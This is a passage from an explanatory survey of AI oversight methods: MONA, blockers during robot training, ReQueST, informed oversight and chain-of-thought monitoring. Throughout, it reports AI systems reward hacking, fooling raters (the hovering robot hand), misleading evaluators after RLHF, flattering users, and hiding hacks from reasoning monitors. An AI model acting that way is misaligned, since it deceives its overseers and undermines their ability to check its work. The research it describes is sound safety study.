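They also report an inconclusive test in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead the models to collude by taking turns winning for a penny. The models tried this but settled on honest bidding under both training methods, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

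### How much should the overseer foresee?

If the overseer correctly forecasts how well an expert would do from each next situation onwards, a MONA learner does at least as well as the expert. At every step, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and forecast. The expert's choice is among the options, so the learner's pick is at least as good. MONA can therefore do better than imitation. If the forecasts are for the best possible policy instead of an expert's, the learner's policy is also the best possible.

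Farquhar and colleagues prove both results, but "best" here means best by the measured reward. In the grid, the highest measured reward comes from blocking the camera. An overseer who forecast that reward perfectly would approve of blocking it, and an agent trained with MONA would learn the hack. The method is safe only if the overseer's forecast leaves out unwanted ways of earning reward, either because the overseer doesn't see them or because the overseer sees them and objects.

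So the way the overseer makes forecasts matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues list six options, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and judges whether the action would help.
2. The overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
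4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and rates the action by the score.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer rates the action by the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the full result goes into the rating, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it for their main experiments. The third can already go wrong. In the loan task, traders might notice the hints in a summary and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then reward the hints without knowing about them. To test the fourth, the researchers had an untrained copy of the model complete the loan decision and used the resulting score as the approval. The learner found a tone that swayed the copy, so hacking returned.

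They also varied how many steps ahead the agent looked in the grid. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, some distance in between gave good results without the agent blocking the camera. The safe range was wider when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, but in practice nobody knows in advance how complicated the simplest hack is. Looking further ahead doesn't always earn more reward. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

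The usual example of what a MONA agent misses is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have seen its value beforehand.

Filan (2025) discussed this with David Lindner, who helped develop the method, in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP. Filan pointed out that Lee and the commentators thought hard about the move rather than dismissing it, so a top player asked to rate it might have given it a fair score. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected that such methods could go well beyond human level in many areas, because people can often recognise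 a good idea, such as a student's research proposal, that they would not have had themselves.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for early 2025 systems because developers could still catch most reward hacking and correct the reward. An ordinary learner will also, almost by definition, earn more of the measured reward than one trained with MONA, so a company that judges its systems by that measure has little reason to switch until it stops trusting it.

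### When the overseer foresees the reward but not the trick

Richard Ngo raises a different objection in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). An overseer who rates an action by imagining its consequences can misjudge those consequences too. In an example that Filan recalls from the essay, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, sees that it will sell well, and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The approval then rewards the first step of a long plan, even though the learner looks only one step ahead.

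Filan and Lindner concluded that an overseer might approve a step that leads to a high reward through a trick if they correctly predict the reward but not how the system will get it. An overseer who doesn't expect the reward has no special reason to approve the step, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick will disapprove. Lindner thought a person who thinks a plan through would rarely predict the reward without seeing the trick, but accepted that this could happen with a prediction market.

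Filan's counterexample was an AI that sets up a company or another program and gives it a target. The overseer can be confident that the company or program will hit the target but unable to tell how. Lindner agreed that approving such a step would amount to rewarding the outcome in advance, and said there was no general answer. Overseers could refuse to approve any step that creates something whose methods they can't follow, but Filan noted that it is hard to tell when a step does that.

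The programming experiment has a milder version of the same weakness. If the overseer had rated only correctness, a trivial test would have scored as well as a thorough one, so training would not have discouraged trivial tests. Lindner thought the rating model probably also favoured thorough tests slightly without being told to, but said the team had not tried a rating based purely on correctness. MONA stops later rewards from favouring the hack, but the overseer still has to rate the good action at least slightly higher.

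*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a precise condition for step ratings to lead to the best final result. Every action that is best by the total of the ratings must also be best by the outcome. If a worse action ranks first, the learner does worse, and if a worse action ties for first, the learner may do worse. A designer who trusts the outcome measure would want the ratings to meet this condition. MONA is for designers who don't trust that measure, and it helps exactly where the overseer ranks an action lower than the measured outcome would.

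### Experiments since 2025

In the grid experiments, the approval came from an exact calculation of how well a properly behaved agent would do. Real overseers would need a learned predictor, so Heath tried one in the same grid. One simple model estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time.

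Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version only once. The agent could barely push a box, so it had little chance to block the camera with one. The result therefore shows that replacing perfect approval with learned approval isn't easy, but it doesn't show whether the replacement is safe. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

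Step ratings can cause problems without the short horizon. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos by ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a rating for each turn to the reward for the result. After 30 updates, the step ratings kept rising while the reward for the result fell. The model went on gathering evidence and often never delivered a video. It ran out of its allowance in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. The researchers largely solved the problem by fading out the step ratings between updates 20 and 30. This is the opposite of MONA's remedy and makes sense only if the measure of the final result is trustworthy.

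Lindner told Filan that the team most wanted a realistic demonstration, which they had attempted but not achieved. Two-step language tasks and a small grid don't show how much performance a useful agent would lose, and none of these experiments involved a physical robot.

### What one step can still do

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and only the penalty for long code limited this. The learner is also still rewarded for making its current action look better than it is. Hubinger (2020) made this point about training on approval in general in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Such training may produce ideas that no person would have had, but it also rewards convincing ideas that turn out to be useless, and the method will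 look better than it is if their flaws take years to show.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept this because they consider hacks within one step easier to detect and usually less harmful. Many mistakes are also easy to undo. In the comments on the blog post, Shah described an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the menu because the overseer wasn't paying attention. Its next action should be to go back, and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row, so the agent wastes a click but still books the table.

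How safe it is to judge each action depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or start something people could not reverse. For example, someone might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of judging its result after a day. Farquhar and colleagues also assume that designers can choose steps with limited effects. Even a half-second step can be too long for a heavy robot at the top of a staircase.

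## How can dangerous actions be prevented while the robot is learning?

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is bad by taking it and getting a low rating. A delivery robot that has never encountered a staircase would have to roll over the top step before the overseer could teach it not to. Trial and error is reasonable for most mistakes. If the robot dawdles in a corridor, the overseer gives it a low rating and it does better next time.

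In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) let the overseer decide which mistakes are too serious to allow during training. An action is *catastrophic* if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and merely sub-optimal if the overseer can tolerate it for a while. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian even once.

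To prevent a dangerous action, the overseer has to step in after the robot chooses it and before the robot moves. A larger penalty can't prevent the first catastrophe, and neither can Christiano's random reviews, because both come after the robot has acted.

### Blocking the action

Saunders and colleagues called their method *human intervention reinforcement learning*. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person checks it before it takes effect.
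2. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.
3. The program records each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
4. After some hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to predict the person's decisions.
5. The person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action for as long as the agent runs.

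The agent can therefore learn that an action is bad without the action ever happening. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, the researchers first set the Blocker to stop anything remotely suspicious. They then relaxed it just enough for the agent to learn the task.

They tested the method on three Atari games, choosing for each an outcome to treat as catastrophic:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
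|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 1 per 200 |

Two of the researchers watched slowed-down games for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

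The researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. A robot at the top of a staircase can also stop at the last moment, but if a robot has already driven onto an icy ramp, blocking its next action may not help.

Blocking was harder in Road Runner because an agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. The agent could therefore gain points by learning any kind of death that the Blocker missed. An early Blocker worked well for about 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The researchers suspect that the Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the others. They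 spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

In Pong, where the forbidden zone is a simple strip of the screen, the Blocker had no such gap. It prevented every catastrophe with agents of other designs too, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the zone.

### Why the Blocker has to stay

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues also had a person block some agents at first, then left them with only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them completely.

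To find out why a trained Pong agent still attempted catastrophes with the Blocker in place, the researchers measured how often it did so under different settings. At first, it attempted one about once in 80 episodes. Making it always choose its most probable action did not lower this rate. Switching off further learning cut the rate by three quarters, and making both changes brought it to zero.

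Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. This suggests *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network forgets what it learned earlier as it adjusts to new experience. An agent that avoids danger gets few reminders of it, so without a Blocker it has to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it.

### The cost of rare catastrophes

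The time a person must spend watching before a Blocker can take over is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. For Pong, Saunders and colleagues give t = 0.8 seconds, ρ = 166 and N = 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of non-stop watching. A robot that starts from good demonstrations poses a similar problem, because it makes fewer dangerous attempts for a Blocker to learn from. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can die by walking off ledges, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for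 at least a year before the agent had reached every room with a ledge.

Even 120 examples provide weak evidence of safety. If a Blocker stopped all of 120 new catastrophes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 catastrophes without a miss. Real dangers also have less in common than positions in Pong, so examples of staircases teach a Blocker little about a child behind a door.

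Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, which would lower ρ. They also suggested calling the person only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory. But then a program has to decide when to call, and like the Blocker, it must not overlook any new kind of catastrophe.

### Rating behaviour that never happened

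Chemists avoid some substances that have never harmed anyone, because they can predict the effects. Saunders and colleagues hoped that an agent with a good model of the world could learn about danger in the same way. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, combined this idea with human ratings in a method called ReQueST:

1. From recordings of earlier behaviour, a program learns a *world model*, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action.
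2. The program uses the world model to compose imaginary behaviour, and the overseer labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Several reward models learn from the labels, and the program uses them to compose more behaviour. This repeats until the overseer is satisfied.
4. The real agent uses the world model to plan, choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The program searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the overseer: cases where the reward models' predictions differ, cases unlike any the overseer has labelled, cases with the lowest predicted reward, and cases with the highest. The lowest-reward cases supply examples of danger, and the highest-reward cases can expose reward hacking before the agent acts. The search addresses the problem of a high ρ because the overseer no longer has to wait for the agent to attempt something dangerous.

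In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained from a corner far from the trap and was then tested from a start near it. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from labels on real behaviour had never encountered the trap during training, and they failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model had at first predicted that going past the goal was even better than reaching it, but the imagined behaviour revealed this mistake and the method corrected it.

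The researchers had designed this test to favour ReQueST. They supplied the world model by hand, let the program ask about any position, and used a simulated overseer who always knew the right label. When the starting corner stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives. In another test, a car-racing game, the world model learned from recordings of random driving, which could be dangerous in a real vehicle.

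In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the random behaviour and the simulated overseer with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge. Overseers then spent 10 hours rating imagined clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. A standard learner fell at least 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by the contractors, but the ReQueST agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard learner collected all three.

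### Asking why a clip is worse

The overseer can also create the imaginary behaviour. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) had a person drive inside the world model of a driving game for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. By comparison, ReQueST's search took more than three minutes to compose a single clip.

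The overseer then compared pairs of clips and stated whether each was safe. The reward model was trained to prefer a clip 100% if it was the only safe one, but to prefer the better clip only 75% if both were safe. Under the formula for comparisons, 75% corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, while a label of 100% keeps pushing the two rewards apart, so safety outweighs speed. After 500 comparisons, which took just over an hour, the car slowed down for bends and spent less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but it scored lower.

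No agent left the road during this training, whereas a standard learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. This comparison excludes the recordings made for the world model, in which the researchers sometimes drove badly on purpose. For real machines, they suggest collecting examples of harmless failures, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam or a robot dropping plastic cups.

Wrong answers about unsafe clips did the most damage. The car still kept to the road when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but the method failed when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips.

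### When the imagined outcome is wrong

A world model can predict success where the real robot would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one on 484 action sequences that had failed in a simulator, and it predicted success for 80% of them. Further training on failures cut this to between 30% and 43%. In the best case, however, the share of real successes that the model marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In tests with a physical arm that moved a cup, training on failures reduced false predictions of success from 90% to 33%.

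These were failed tasks, not accidents, but the same error would mislead an overseer, who has no reason to mark an apparent success as unsafe. The remedy also requires someone to carry out the failures, in a simulator or on the robot. Some dangers have no harmless near miss to learn from. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where no harm occurs until the gripper opens.

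Imagined behaviour is also useful for testing a robot that has finished training. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used a video model to predict how a robot would behave in scenes with added hazards. In one clip, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The researchers reproduced both mistakes with real props. A dangerous clip is a good reason to run a careful real test, but a safe clip is only weak evidence that the robot is safe, because the clips lasted just eight seconds and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

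### Blockers on real robots

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) used a learned blocker while a robot arm practised plugging in a USB connector. The arm could do harm by pressing too hard or touching other parts of the circuit board. A network trained on human-labelled failures estimates the risk that a proposed action will cause either event, and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is high or there is little evidence, another policy, trained on 200 human demonstrations, takes over and moves the arm to safety.

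| What checked the arm's actions | Unsafe events per three-hour session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 71% |
| Risk estimate only | 32 | 66% |
| Risk estimate and strength of evidence | 15 | 83% |

Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous only partly addresses the weakness that the Road Runner agent exploited. The network detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but 57% when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is one every twelve minutes, which may be tolerable when a robot is handling a connector but not when it is near a staircase.

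False alarms are also a problem when dangerous actions are rare. The monitor in *WAtcher* (2026) predicts the result of an action before the robot takes it. On two sets of real-robot data, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe cases, was 81.0% and 77.4%. If it were 81% accurate on both, and one action in a thousand were dangerous, it would raise about 234 false alarms for every correct one and miss 19% of the dangerous actions.

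People therefore still have to stand by, although *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) notes that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long they can stay vigilant. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, with a person as backup. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends saving human attention for moments such as just before an irreversible contact or when the robot reaches a state it hasn't trained on. It also warns that fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean less work for people, who may spend the saved time labelling outcomes, demonstrating corrections and checking the automatic monitors.

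## What happens when the overseer misjudges an action?

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which was better. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

People rated what they believed had happened, so training favoured any behaviour that made them believe the robot had succeeded. Nobody had pressed the wrong key, and a reward model that predicted people's answers perfectly would not have prevented this.

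Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the hand tries to grasp the ball, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly knocks the ball away. It can also hover in front of the ball, which on video looks exactly like a successful grasp. An overseer who sees either one thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand has the ball, and scores it 0.8.

| Action | True value | Average rating |
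|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Hover in front of the ball | 0 | 0.8 |

It doesn't help for the overseer to be more suspicious of every apparent grasp. If the overseer puts the chance of a grasp at only 10%, hovering earns 0.1 and trying to grasp earns 0.06. Hovering always earns more because it produces the promising picture every time. The white lines work because they make hovering look different from a real grasp, so hovering earns 0 and a real grasp earns 1.

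The overseer's beliefs may have been accurate at first. If eight in ten such pictures showed real grasps early in training, 0.8 was the right rating then, but it became too high as training made hovering more common.

### When part of the action is hidden

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when the overseer sees only part of what the system does. They assumed that the overseer forms a belief about the hidden part and tends to prefer the behaviour that is better according to that belief. With unlimited comparisons, a standard algorithm then learns how good each policy looks:

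apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Each term is an average over everything the policy does. Hovering gives 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Trying to grasp gives 0.6 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.48, where the 0.12 is subtracted because the overseer underrates each successful grasp by 0.2.

When the policy that looks best to the overseer isn't the best one, it has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. So the overseer either overestimates it by more than the best policy (*deceptive inflation*, in Lang and colleagues' terms) or underestimates it by less (*overjustification*). This result holds whenever the same events always look the same to the overseer, whether or not the system intends to deceive.

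Overjustification means sacrificing too much to look good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A delivery robot might detour past the lobby camera with every parcel because the overseer would otherwise suspect it of losing some.

Researchers tested both failures on an agent that installs software while a simulated overseer reads only the log. In one task, the agent could install a package called CUDA normally, install it with error messages switched off, or skip it. In the other, it could install a package called NumPy with normal logging, install it with a long log that the overseer would rather not read, or skip it. Normal logging records nothing if the installation succeeds.

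| Package | What the overseer made of a log that didn't mention it | Result of standard training | Result when the algorithm knew the overseer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% likely that the agent hid a failure | Hid error messages | Still hid them |
| CUDA | 90% likely that the agent hid a failure | Tried to install it openly, though skipping it was best | Skipped it |
| NumPy | 90% likely that the agent installed it | Skipped it | Installed it normally, which was best |
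| NumPy | 10% likely that the agent installed it | Installed it with the long log | Installed it normally, which was best |

The agent trained by the trusting overseer skipped the work, while the one trained by the suspicious overseer wasted effort proving it had done the work.

### Can the algorithm allow for the overseer's mistakes?

Lang and colleagues propose attaching each rating to what the overseer believed happened rather than to what actually happened, as shown in the last column of the table. If people praised the hovering hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, their praise is evidence that they like grasping. An algorithm that accounted for the mistake could then reward real grasps.

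This worked in three of the four cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute the one CUDA success to luck. It failed in the other CUDA case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the overseer's choices reveal only an average value for the two possibilities. Those choices fit a reward function that strongly favours switching the messages off just as well as one that penalises it, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

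In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) give a condition under which this ambiguity disappears. They describe behaviour by its features and assume that the overseer's rating is the sum of the values of the features the overseer thinks are present. The algorithm can recover the true values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the overseer believed were present.

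In a simplified version of one of their examples, an overseer gives 3 points to a working program and doesn't notice its security hole. If the overseer never notices a hole in any program, the ratings are compatible with any opinion about holes, including approval. Now suppose the overseer notices a hole in another working program and rates it −5. A hole must therefore count for −8, and the algorithm can correct the earlier program's score from 3 to −5 even though the overseer still hasn't found the hole in it.

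To make this correction, the algorithm needs information that the earlier program contains a hole and that the overseer missed it. Engineers who had that information could usually just tell the overseer, so the method would be most useful if the information came from another source. Lang and Forré, whose paper contains only theory, suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained networks to model what people notice and believe.

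Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs do limited damage if there is no ambiguity. But they also constructed a case with ambiguity in which an algorithm that accounts for the overseer's beliefs can learn a worse policy than one that ignores them. For the robot hand, white lines are a much better solution than modeling what people think they see.

### Language models that learned to look right

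Researchers have measured the problem most carefully in language models, because they can use questions with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models that are small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

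| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

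The models' answers were barely more correct after training. Guessing would give a wrong answer half the time, and the evaluators in the top row ended up being wrong more often than that.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in their collection, because the students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The model learned to write programs that passed the students' tests but failed more difficult ones, and that were harder to read. On the questions, it learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

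All of the rewards came from reward models and simple tests that stood in for human judgment, not from the people who later judged the answers. The experiment therefore shows that tricks learned from a stand-in can work on real people, but not that a model learns the weaknesses of its own overseers. The evaluators were also in a hurry. An overseer with an afternoon for each program would have caught more of the errors, which is an argument for Christiano's plan to review a few decisions slowly instead of many quickly.

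A system can also earn undeserved approval by flattering its overseer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of its release because the updated model praised users excessively and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Users could tell whether an answer was pleasant to read, but they often couldn't judge whether its advice was good.

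Deference to users still hurt performance in 2026. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which the model passed 67.4% of a set of computer tasks, but only 36.0% when the researchers added plausible but wrong advice. Warning the model about bad suggestions recovered some of the loss. The test doesn't show whether the model learned this deference from human ratings.

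What a model believes about its judge can also affect its behaviour directly. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the model DeepSeek v4 Pro decided whether to exploit loopholes in a task partly based on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, testers can count only the cheating they recognise.

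### Rating before or after the consequences

The overseer could avoid some mistakes by waiting to see how an action turns out. Suppose a warehouse robot can pile boxes in a tall stack or a low one. A tall stack is worth 10 points if it stands and −20 if it falls overnight, which happens 30% of the time. A low stack takes up more floor space but is always worth 6. The overseer thinks tall stacks fall only 5% of the time.

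| | Tall stack | Low stack |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the day | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 | 6 |
| Average rating the next morning | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 6 |

The robot learns to build tall stacks if the overseer rates them in the evening, and low stacks if the overseer rates them the next morning. A single morning rating can reward luck, since seven in ten tall stacks get full marks, but the average is accurate after enough nights. If a stack fell only once in ten thousand nights but killed someone when it did, the robot would learn of the danger too late.

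One way to avoid waiting for an action's consequences is to simulate them. *RLHS* (2025) presents Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated future before they rate an AI adviser's answer. In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced advice that served users better than training on immediate reactions did, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers caution that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

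The overseer can't correct a mistake in hindsight if the later evidence looks the same as the earlier evidence. A robot hand that hovers near a ball but seems to be holding it will look the same a minute later. The overseer needs evidence that would look different if the grasp were real, such as whether the ball rises when the hand does.

Waiting also makes exploitation of the ratings a more serious danger, as Christiano warned on Arbital. Simulation doesn't always prevent this. In MONA's loan experiment, hacking returned when the approval came from a simulated result. But that result came from a flawed score, whereas the evaluators in *RLHS* judged the simulated future for themselves.

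Hindsight is therefore most useful when people predict badly but recognise a good outcome when they see one, as with the boxes. Foresight is better when people understand the action but could be fooled by its results. In the loan experiment, for example, an honest reader might object to a loaded summary of an applicant but would see nothing wrong with the high score it led to.

### What the result doesn't show

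Suppose an AI is supposed to paint original pictures, but it copies an obscure painting that the overseer has never seen. The overseer rates the copy highly for originality. Looking at the picture for longer won't help, because nothing in it shows that it is a copy. Christiano used the example of original art to explain *informed oversight*, the problem of giving the overseer the relevant knowledge that the judged system has.

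An overseer can be smarter than the system and still miss what it did wrong. If the system copies a painting and presents it as original, an overseer without help might have to compare it with millions of paintings to detect the copying, while the system needed to know only one. Similarly, if a kitchen robot wipes the table with the cloth it has just used on the floor, the table looks clean, and only someone who knows where the cloth has been would give the robot a low rating.

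How hard this is to solve depends on where the system keeps its knowledge. If the painter looked up the original in a database, the overseer can read a list of what it retrieved. If it memorised the painting during training, the knowledge is spread across the numbers in its network, so the overseer has no such list to read. The overseer could ask the system, but it might give whatever answer earns the best rating. Lang and colleagues describe extracting this kind of knowledge from a model as an unsolved problem.

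A system can also fool its overseer without having any information that would reveal the mistake. The simulated hand tried various positions, one earned more reward because people misjudged depth, and training made that position more common. This could happen even if the hand's network never represented people's errors about depth or the difference between holding a ball and seeming to. In such cases, access to the system's knowledge wouldn't help, and the overseer has to find the flaw in their own view of the scene.

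### Plans built on concepts no human has

In the cases so far, an overseer with the right information could have judged correctly. Christiano worried that this might not always be true. An AI that learns its own model of the world may rely on concepts that have no counterpart in human thought, and some steps of its plans may make sense only in terms of those concepts. The overseer might not understand those steps even after a patient explanation.

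People can sometimes trust a concept without understanding it. Suppose a delivery robot's network contains a quantity that nobody can name but that rises before the lifts get crowded. The overseer can check for a month whether it predicts crowding, then approve a plan that relies on it. Christiano thought this kind of evidence would often be enough. He expected trouble when a system no longer separates predicting from planning, so that the only forecast in its reasoning that anyone could test is that the plan will turn out very well.

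In the worst case Christiano described, people can understand neither the most productive plan nor the process that produced it. They can find out whether the plan is safe only by carrying it out, and no AI that works in a more comprehensible way can make it safe. Approving each action would then give little protection, since the overseer could base approval only on the system's record. Christiano thought this case was unlikely but admitted that he had no compelling argument against it.

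Wen and colleagues' results suggest that oversight can fail much earlier than this. Their evaluators knew what a correct program was but couldn't check one properly in ten minutes.

### Reading the system's reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives the overseer some of the information that informed oversight requires. For example, the painter's notes might mention the painting it copied. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI had an ordinary language model, GPT-4o, look for reward hacking by a more advanced model that was writing software. GPT-4o caught much more reward hacking when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. The more advanced model often wrote explicitly in its reasoning how it planned to get round the task.

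But the written reasoning can leave things out, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned, and it becomes even less reliable if training rewards reasoning that looks good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

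If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, there would be 1,260 by the end. The number that appeared in the reasoning would fall from 888 to about 801, while the number missing from it would rise from 112 to about 459. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would wrongly conclude that hacking had fallen by about 10%.

The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. However, in a similar run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The penalty rewarded the appearance of good behaviour, much as the video clips had with the robot hand. An overseer who wants to learn from a model's reasoning has to leave it out of the rating, and Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise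 what its models write in their reasoning.

Even untouched reasoning has limits as evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. The copied painting is such a case, because the picture itself shows no sign of the problem. Some systems also do part of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to reason outside the usual sequence of steps. A network that turns camera images directly into joint movements, like the simpler robot controllers, writes no reasoning.

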